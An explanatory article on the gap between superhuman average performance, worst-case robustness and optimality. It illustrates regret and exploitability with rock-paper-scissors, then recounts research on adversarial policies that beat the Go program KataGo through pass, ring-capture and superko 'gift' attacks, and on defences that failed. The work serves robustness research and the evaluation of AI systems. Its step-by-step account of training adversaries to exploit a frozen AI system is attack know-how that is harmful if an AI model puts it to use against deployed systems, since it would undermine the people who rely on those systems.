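# What superhuman average performance does and does not justify when work is delegated to AI

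## What is the difference between beating the best humans, withstanding adversaries and being optimal?

In artificial intelligence (AI), superhuman performance means doing a task better on average than the best human experts, on the same cases and under stated conditions. The best-known early examples are from board games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers have since compared AI systems with doctors reading medical images, and driverless cars with human drivers. Hospitals, regulators and companies rely on such comparisons to decide how much work to give a machine and how closely to watch it.

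A system that performs well on average may still not be robust or optimal. Robustness is how well it holds up against an adversary, meaning a person or program that chooses inputs to make it fail. It is optimal if no improvement is possible. A system can have one of these properties without the others. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional, loses to weak players who know how to steer it into one kind of position. Some ways of playing a game also win nothing, even though no opponent can beat them.

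### Average loss, worst-case loss and regret

Let p stand for a policy, the rule by which a system chooses what to do, and x for a case it meets, such as a scan, a stretch of road or an opponent in a game. The loss L(p, x) measures how badly the policy does on that case; a negative loss is a gain. Some cases turn up more often than others, and a probability distribution D records how often. The average loss is

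A(p) = E[L(p, x)], where x follows D.

E stands for the expected value, which here means the loss on each case weighted by how often that case occurs. The worst-case loss ignores frequency altogether:

W(p) = max over x of L(p, x).

Regret measures the distance from the best average that any policy could reach:

R(p) = A(p) − min over q of A(q), where q runs over all available policies.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work these out by hand. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. If the opponent keeps to those proportions, always playing scissors beats paper in 60% of rounds and loses to rock in 25%, for an average gain of 0.35 a round. Always playing paper would gain 0.10, and always playing rock would lose 0.45.

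Suppose that D consists only of opponents with this habit. A program that counts their moves will settle on scissors, and from then on its average loss is −0.35. No policy does better against these opponents, so the program's regret is zero. Real people have habits too, though subtler ones. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts a person's next move from the last two rounds, and people lose to it on average.

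If the predicting program's choice follows mechanically from the moves so far, an opponent with a copy of the program can enter those moves, read off the next choice and play whatever beats it. The program then loses every round, so W(p) = 1, the highest loss the game allows. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) state in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* that any deterministic policy, one that leaves nothing to chance, is fully exploitable in this game.

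A player who picks each move at random with probability one third escapes this. Whatever the opponent does, the random player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, for an average of zero. Running the player's code doesn't help the opponent, because the code doesn't determine the next random draw. But the average is also zero against someone who plays paper 60% of the time, so the random player's regret against that opponent is 0.35. The protection comes from the unpredictability, not the even split. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* describes an opponent who rotates through rock, paper and scissors in order. That opponent also plays each move a third of the time, but anyone who notices the rotation can win every round.

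### Exploitability and the two senses of "optimal"

Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game: whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every such game with finitely many strategies has a value, v, which is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee against all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Writing u(p, o) for the average payoff of p against opponent o,

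e(p) = v − min over o of u(p, o).

Since a loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, e(p) equals W(p) minus the lowest worst-case loss any policy can reach. Exploitability is therefore the worst-case counterpart of regret, which uses the average. It is 1 for the predicting program and 0 for the random player.

"Optimal" therefore has two senses. A policy with zero regret is optimal on average over the stated cases, and one with zero exploitability is optimal against the worst opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, zero exploitability is equivalent to secure play. If e(p) = 0, then p guarantees v, and by the definition of v no policy guarantees more. Conversely, a policy that guarantees as much as possible guarantees v, so its exploitability is zero. When both players use such policies, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching strategy alone. *Student of Games* (2021)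 calls equilibrium play in these games "perfect defence", meaning that on average it does not lose to any opponent, even one who has prepared specially for it. (In a game that favours one side, this holds when the players take both sides equally often.) According to the same paper, the guarantee means less outside two-player zero-sum games, for example in games with three or more players.

There are compromises between the two kinds of optimum. For example, a player could choose scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. This player gains about 0.27 points a round against the habitual opponents, roughly three quarters of what the predicting program gains. An opponent who knows the probabilities can win at most a third of a point a round on average, whereas the predicting program would lose a full point.

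| Way of playing | Average gain against the habitual opponents | Regret | Average gain against the best-suited opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then always play scissors | 0.35 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Two thirds scissors, one third paper | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a general method for finding such compromises. The player prepares for an opponent who follows the predicted habit with some fixed probability and otherwise plays to beat the player. At some probabilities, the player becomes much less exploitable and loses only a little of the gain.

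How much the player gains for taking this risk depends on the opponent. Suppose someone plays paper 34% of the time and the other two moves 33% each. Always playing scissors is still the policy with zero regret, but it now wins an average of only 0.01 a round and would lose 1 a round to an opponent who always played rock. Minimising average loss ignores that risk because D gives such an opponent zero probability.

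Exploitability also has limits as a measure. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best-suited opponent. Exploitability doesn't measure how hard the winning line is to find, which matters a great deal in practice. Nobody can compute it exactly in large games such as Go, which has something like 10^170 decision points. Researchers can instead train an adversary and see how much it wins. The result gives a lower bound on exploitability, but an adversary that finds no weakness may not have searched well enough. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average return nor resistance to a dedicated opponent is generally sufficient on its own, and they propose measuring both.

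### Better than which humans?

In the notation above, a policy is superhuman when A(p) < A(h), where h stands for the best human experts. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term because it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human or humanity collectively.

Proposed definitions differ widely. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, grade systems by percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher threshold for artificial superintelligence, which would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a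 single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise raise the threshold over time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a lower baseline, for human-level performance, based on a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could comfortably pass that baseline and still be worse than every specialist in the field.

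Whether a program counts as superhuman can depend on which humans it is compared with. For years researchers scored programs that play Atari video games on a scale where 0% was a random player and 100% a standard human tester. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put the human world records on the same scale. The median record across the games was about 4,400%, while the median score for Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, was about 200%. Rainbow typically beat the standard tester but fell far short of the best humans.

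The conditions under which people are tested matter as much as the choice of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that time, tools and incentives all affect human scores, and that a poorly run human sample can set the baseline artificially low. Conditions can also raise the baseline. Some of the experts whose scores *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses had eight hours per task and access to AI tools, which may have increased their scores. Whether that is a flaw depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If the realistic alternative is a person driving with modern safety aids, comparing the car with a person driving without them is less informative.

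Suppose the comparison is fair and the system does have the better average. It may still do worse than people on particular cases. Case-by-case dominance is the stronger property that this never happens:

L(p, x) ≤ L(h, x) for every case x, with h now a competent human.

Where single cases are too noisy to compare, the same condition can apply to the average within each type of case. A better overall average does not guarantee that the condition is met. Suppose one opponent in a thousand runs the predicting program's code, while the other 999 still favor paper. The program's average gain falls only from 0.35 to 0.349, which is still excellent. But it loses every round against that one opponent, and a person, who has no code to copy, would almost certainly do better. A test is quite likely to miss this. If the testers pick 1,000 opponents at random from a very large pool, there is a 37% chance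 that none of them runs the program's code.

Contests between rock-paper-scissors programs show the same pattern without any contrived opponent. In the pool of 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues use, Greenberg has the highest average return, but only five of the other 42 programs do worse than Greenberg against every opponent.

### Which properties imply which

Dominance supports more conclusions than the other properties. If a policy does at least as well as a person on every case, its average is at least as good however often each case occurs, and its worst-case loss is no higher. The policy may still be unsafe, because where people fail badly, it can fail equally badly and still be dominant.

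A system with zero regret over D performs at least as well on average as any human, provided that the available policies include whatever the humans do. Zero regret guarantees nothing about performance against adversaries, as the predicting program shows. Being superhuman guarantees even less, since a superhuman system may be far from both the best attainable average and the best attainable worst case.

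Zero exploitability guarantees that no human wins in the long run. It does not make a player superhuman on average if players are measured by how much they win against a pool of weaker opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a person who notices that the pool tends to play paper will win more from it than a random player does. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no move is a mistake against random play. In chess and Go, a human who errs against perfect play can turn a drawn or won position into a lost one, and perfect play then wins. Good average play and good worst-case play are therefore much more alike in Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go, unlike many domains outside games, has no fundamental trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on adversarial ones. A player who never errs from a winning position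 beats both weak and strong opponents without having to guess their habits.

The policy with the best average can also be fragile outside games, for the same reason as the program that always plays scissors. Suppose a system sorts images partly by a background detail that goes with the right answer 99 times in 100. If the detail carries information that nothing else in the image supplies, using it lowers the average loss, and a policy that ignores it will have some regret. But an adversary can then make the system fail by changing only that detail. The worst-case loss is also harder to interpret here than in a game. W(p) is usually as bad as it can be over every conceivable image, for people as well as machines, because some images are too corrupted for anyone to read. The measure is informative only when the set of x is limited to inputs that an adversary could really produce, or that someone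 could fairly expect the system to handle.

### Distribution shift

Average loss is always an average over some distribution of cases, D. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which people tested a system and those it handles in use. The policy stays the same, but its average loss changes because the tested cases occur at different rates or because cases appear that the test did not contain.

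In the running example, a small change in the opponents' habits can turn the program's gain into a loss. Suppose they swap their frequencies for rock and paper, so that they now play rock 60% of the time and paper 25%. A program that has stopped learning and keeps playing scissors now loses 0.35 a round instead of gaining 0.35. A program that keeps learning will recover, but it loses rounds until it adapts. Arai and colleagues observe this in human players, who regain ground when they abruptly change their pattern and the program's model of them becomes outdated.

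An adversary is a more hostile source of new cases, because the adversary chooses them with the policy's weaknesses in view. If a share s of opponents run the predicting program's code, its average gain is

0.35 × (1 − s) − s,

which reaches zero when s is about 0.26. So the program can tolerate quite a few such opponents, as long as something keeps them to a minority. Often nothing does. Once a way of winning is public, everyone with a reason to use it can use it, and s may climb towards 1. The random player's average stays at zero throughout.

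Testing cannot remove the problem entirely. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that nobody can evaluate a system on every possible input or condition of use, so benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use a sample that ought to be representative. Even testing the right inputs may not be enough if people use the system differently in practice. Morris and colleagues estimated that the image generator DALL-E 2 was "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most users found it too hard to write the prompts that produced its best images.

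### What deployment and oversight decisions consist of

Deciding to deploy a system largely means deciding which cases it will receive. A hospital might send it routine chest X-rays from adults and keep children's scans for radiologists. A taxi company might run driverless cars in one city and suspend them in snow. Such restrictions change D and can remove cases on which the system is known to be weak. The deployer also decides how far to delegate. Delegation means letting the system's output take effect without a human making the same decision first, so a program that only offers a second opinion involves no delegation.

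Oversight is human or automated checking that can correct, overrule or stop the system. Its designers must decide what share of outputs to check, whether to check them before or after they take effect, and what should trigger a closer look. They must also decide who may override the system, meaning replace its decision in a particular case, and who may switch it off.

Capability limits these choices but does not settle them. Morris and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert, and as a fully autonomous agent. They write that a more capable system "unlocks" higher levels, but that people may still have good reason to choose a lower one. They suggest that even with fully self-driving cars on the market, people might drive manually to teach a learner, to hold a licensing test, or in extreme weather when the sensors are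 unreliable.

Average loss matters most where cases arrive without anyone choosing them, although whether a better average is enough also depends on other conditions, such as how much harm a single failure can do. Exploitability and worst-case loss matter where outsiders can choose the inputs and stand to gain from a failure. If a system dominated its human checker, meaning that it did at least as well on every case, overriding its decision with the checker's could never improve the expected result. Without dominance, some overrides would help, but only if the checker can tell which cases need them. Finding those cases in advance takes an audit, a structured search for the kinds of case on which a system fails.

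## How can a Go program that beats professionals lose to a weak opponent?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the group and removes its stones. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is the number of grid points they occupy or surround, plus a small bonus for the player who moved second.

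### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

Before each move the program also looks ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. This builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the search works its way down the tree, and at each step it follows the move c with the highest value of

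V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions examined after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. N(c) is the number of times the search has tried c, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. On each visit, the search follows a path to a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages along the path. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

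Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the search results and its win estimates match the game results. A better network improves the search, which supplies better moves to learn from. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs) and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers later contributed much more computing power.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a 2022 version of KataGo, its strongest reliably rated network at the time. They estimate that it played like a weak professional with no search and better than any human beyond about 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it over 600 Elo points above the world's top-ranked player, a rating gap that predicts it would win about 97% of games. They estimated this indirectly, using games between programs to compare KataGo with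 ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The estimate therefore assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

### Training an adversary against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that would beat KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, not by being better at Go. They allowed themselves to feed any position to KataGo's network and read its outputs, but not to look at the numbers inside it. KataGo stayed frozen, so it learned nothing from its losses. The opponent had to follow the ordinary rules.

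The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40, and it started from random values. It played many games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Its search also differed from KataGo's. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own network, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's network, sampling a move from its probabilities whenever it was KataGo's turn in the search tree. The search could then find lines of play that a sensible opponent would refute but KataGo would not. This method treats KataGo as if it played without searching. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating KataGo's full search, which is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the size of that search.

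The adversary began as a random network, which would lose to any competent player, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it won more than half its games against one version, it moved on to a stronger one. After it could beat the strongest network without search, they raised KataGo's search budget in steps, up to 131,072 visits a move. Training took about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier copy of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move.

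### The pass attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% of KataGo's computation. It secures one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from some scattered stones that a human would regard as lost. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passes. The adversary also passes, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules for computer play, an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither side. KataGo therefore scores no points for most of the area it seemed to control, while the adversary keeps its corner.

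Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo play more like a human, so those settings don't explain the early pass. Some people blame them because human players would agree to remove the lost stones before scoring, but KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in these games. The attack stops working once KataGo searches even 32 visits a move.

The researchers patched the flaw by hand with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is certainly its own. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, which the patched program couldn't do. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

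### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the new adversary won in a different way, by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game. The adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary begins a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. From move 74 the adversary encloses the ring from outside, over more than 100 moves. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. Instead it plays elsewhere and loses the ring. In games like this KataGo's win estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one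 move before the capture.

Wu proposed an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay from early 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. This works for a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can return to where it started, and the network can count the same liberties again. It might count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, so the ring would look safe when it is nearly lost.

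There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that breaking it usually corrects the network's judgment, even when the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by as little as one stone and found that completing the ring sharply changed a few channels in one of the network's later layers. The double counting is less certain, and Wu put the probability that the general explanation is right at a little over 70%. The project page *Vision transformer* describes a Go program that is also vulnerable, though its network is not convolutional.

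The rarity of large rings may explain KataGo's weakness better than its type of network does. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. KataGo learns from games against itself, and rings hardly affect its average result over those games. Self-play also does little to make rings more common, because an opponent with the same blind spot has no reason to aim for one.

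### More search, other programs and human attackers

More search makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop it. The adversary used only 600 visits a move in all of these matches, which were against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

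The win rate at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo takes more than an hour per move at that setting on a high-end home computer, so few users could run a longer search. The search also depends on the network that misjudges the rings. If the capture is still many moves away, the network rates the ring as safe in most of the positions the search reaches, and most visits go to other lines of play. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

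KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, which stopped this adversary but not a retrained one. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, they have also released a network based on transformers, the design behind large language models. These win rates therefore describe the 2022 program, not the current one.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where they should beat any human. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs. One of the researchers noted in the essay's comments that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the top 250.

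People were better than the adversary at using the attack against other programs. Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring but had fallen too far behind elsewhere. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Human games*, another of the project's pages, records his wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and six wins in nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

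### Why the winner can be a weak player

Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on the KGS Go server and earned a novice's rank. So a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices.

No single rating can describe this cycle. Elo gives each player one number and predicts every result from the difference between the two players' numbers. Winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the adversary's results against KataGo would make it by far the strongest player in the world, while its results against people place it near the bottom. Any set of Elo ratings must therefore be badly wrong about at least one of these pairings.

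The cycle is possible because the players win in different ways. KataGo beats professionals by choosing slightly better moves throughout the game. The adversary instead steers towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. A novice who sees that the ring is in danger defends it, and the adversary has no other way to win. Rock-paper-scissors has a similar cycle built into its rules, whereas the cycle in Go results from KataGo's mistake.

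Many researchers had hoped that self-play would remove such weaknesses. In idealised versions of self-play, the players provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training only approximates that process.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Go programs probably aren't superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Wu said in 2024 that strong Go programs were "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, said his team had started to say "typically superhuman".

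One objection to the essay is that a computer found the winning strategy, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's training computation, and a human only carried it out. The essay's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits their wins to the computer. Pelrine also had to understand the idea and adapt it to each game, since no fixed sequence of moves would have worked. Who deserves the credit matters for comparing human ingenuity with machines, but it matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on the program, because the program loses either way.

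The definition of superhuman performance gives a clearer answer, because it asks for an average over stated cases. Suppose that KataGo wins 97% of its games against top professionals, while the best human wins half. Now let a share s of opponents play like the adversary, which beats KataGo 97% of the time but always loses to the human. KataGo's win rate is

0.97 × (1 − s) + 0.03 × s,

and the human's is

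0.5 × (1 − s) + s.

The two are equal when s is about 0.33. On these rough figures KataGo is superhuman as long as fewer than a third of its opponents use the attack. In ordinary play before 2022 the share was close to zero, and Wu's description was accurate. In a match against a professional who had studied the attack, s would in effect be 1, and the essay would probably be right about the program of that time. (Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo in 2026 is a separate matter, since he had a two-stone head start and apparently didn't use this attack.)

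KataGo lacks case-by-case dominance, because it loses ring positions that beginners can save. Its exploitability is also high. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is zero. At 4,096 visits KataGo averages 0.027 − 0.973 = −0.946 against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits this lower bound is about 0.44, with a wide margin of error because it comes from only 50 games.

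Nobody has a comparable figure for the best humans. No one can freeze a professional and play a million practice games against them, so professionals may have weaknesses that nobody has found. Unlike a frozen program, though, they can learn from a loss. Someone who lost a large ring in the first game would probably watch for the same trick in the second, whereas the program on KGS kept losing to it.

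### What the attacker needed

To find the attack, Wang and colleagues needed unlimited queries to KataGo's network, about a million practice games against an unchanging opponent, and over 2,000 GPU-days. They could lose practice games without consequence and determine the winner automatically from the rules. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness.

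An attacker has the same access to any AI system that people can download, and to commercial software that runs on the customer's own computer, where the seller can't see or limit what the customer tries. A company that keeps its system on its own servers can cap queries, block accounts that seem to be probing for weaknesses, and replace the model. Replacing it helps only if the new version doesn't share the flaw.

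Attackers usually have a harder time getting access to AI systems in medicine and driving. Someone trying to fool a hospital's scan reader could hardly submit a million altered scans unnoticed. An attacker can put a misleading object on a road, but would need a copy of a driverless car's software or a good simulator to practise against it thousands of times. In these settings, rare cases that arise by chance may be a bigger concern than deliberate attacks.

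Restricting access to a system protects it less when a similar system is open to study. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Pelrine did something similar on the Go server KGS. He had no access to his opponent's network and needed only to study the adversary's games against KataGo.

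## Can a superhuman game program be made robust?

When Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, nobody had prepared it to resist an adversary. Tseng and colleagues, four of whom had worked on that attack, later tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defenders because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and even a novice can learn to stop the ring attack. All three defences still failed against the new adversaries.

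### Three measures of robustness

Exploitability does not reflect how hard a weakness is to find or whether a person would share it, so Tseng and colleagues used three other measures.

Human robustness concerns mistakes that a person would have avoided. Suppose an observer knows where the program will go wrong and asks a person of ordinary skill to choose those moves instead. If the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program isn't human-robust. Because the observer picks the moment, the person needs neither hindsight nor the skill to outplay the program over a whole game. Human robustness is close to case-by-case dominance, but it ignores small differences and lucky guesses. The test also applies only to a stated set of opponents. Otherwise no program could pass, because the possible opponents would include an unbeatable one that resigns as soon as a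 human takes over.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games against the program, while searching no more per move than the program does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so the known attack that took the least computation gives only an upper limit. For an adversary that wins half its games, the computation needed can't exceed what it took to train the program, because an attacker could repeat that training and get an equally strong program.

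Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues matched each program against a copy of itself that had a fixed search budget. If more search helps less against the adversary than against the copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently.

### Training on known attacks

KataGo's developers began the first defence in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of ring. This let KataGo learn from positions that its own games almost never produced. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%.

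Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had used. Its win rate rose to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy. Win rates depended on how far KataGo searched. Against the strongest network from the end of 2023, one retuned adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move and 27% when it used 65,536.

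Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit and then needs to take one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, so superko forbids it, and a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one input to its network marks the moves it forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

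In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May the retuned ring attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. They then trained another adversary, which makes a larger ring. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and in 56% at 65,536.

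People could learn the new attacks too. According to *Positional adversarial training*, one of the project's web pages, Kellin Pelrine used the first retuned ring attack to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but he needed more than 20 attempts. With the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits after two failures. His gift attack succeeded when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

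### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was meant to find new attacks before an outsider did. Tseng and colleagues took the undefended 2022 network and trained it to resist the original adversary. They then retrained the adversary to beat the newly trained network, trained the network again, and continued for nine rounds. During the network's training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself.

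Each new version of the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, and stayed resistant to earlier adversaries. But the ninth and last adversary still beat the final network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary's training, including all the earlier rounds, amounted to 26% of the network's.

To imitate an outside attacker, who would not have taken part in the earlier rounds, the researchers took an early adversary that had not yet learned ring attacks and trained it against the final network only. It learned its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much computation as the network's training. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training did not help. A second new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed at high visit counts. An attacker with limited computation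 would therefore do well against this network at 512 visits, which is already a superhuman setting, but badly if the network's owner ran a longer search.

The defence also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one. Go has no fundamental trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength, but a network's size and amount of training are limited, and the defended network probably learned little about normal Go from games against an opponent with a weak, odd strategy.

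### A different kind of network

The third defence tested Wu's theory that KataGo misjudges rings because its network is convolutional. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. They estimated that at 32,768 visits it played as well as the best professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner pattern.

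The original adversary, which wasn't trained against this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program itself. Since the program is a transformer, convolution can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, although a much deeper transformer might still behave differently.

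Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a more likely cause. One possible remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a trial of this in a two-player fighting game. Programs trained with such methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. People could still beat the programs fairly consistently by staying defensive and timing low kicks well.

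### What the defences achieved

The table shows the new adversaries' win rates at the search settings for which Tseng and colleagues report them. The last column shows each adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended program's training.

| Defence | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
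| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retuned ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Independent ring | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retuned ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer program had little training and the adversary inherited the original attack.

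None of the defended programs was human-robust. An amateur could avoid their losing mistakes virtually every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is lost. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, says that attackers did need more computation than they had needed against the undefended KataGo. This is clearest at high search settings. At 256 visits, however, the independent ring attack learned to beat the nine-round network sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one.

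Over the nine rounds, training the network to resist known attacks took only an eighteenth of the computation used to train the adversaries. That helps an operator who can see a failure, patch it and carry on, as someone running a Go server can, but it helps much less where the first failure does serious harm. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, especially if researchers find ways to generate attacks with less computation or networks learn to generalise from fewer examples. They also suggest updating a program while an attacker is still practising against it, so that the attacker has no fixed version to train against.

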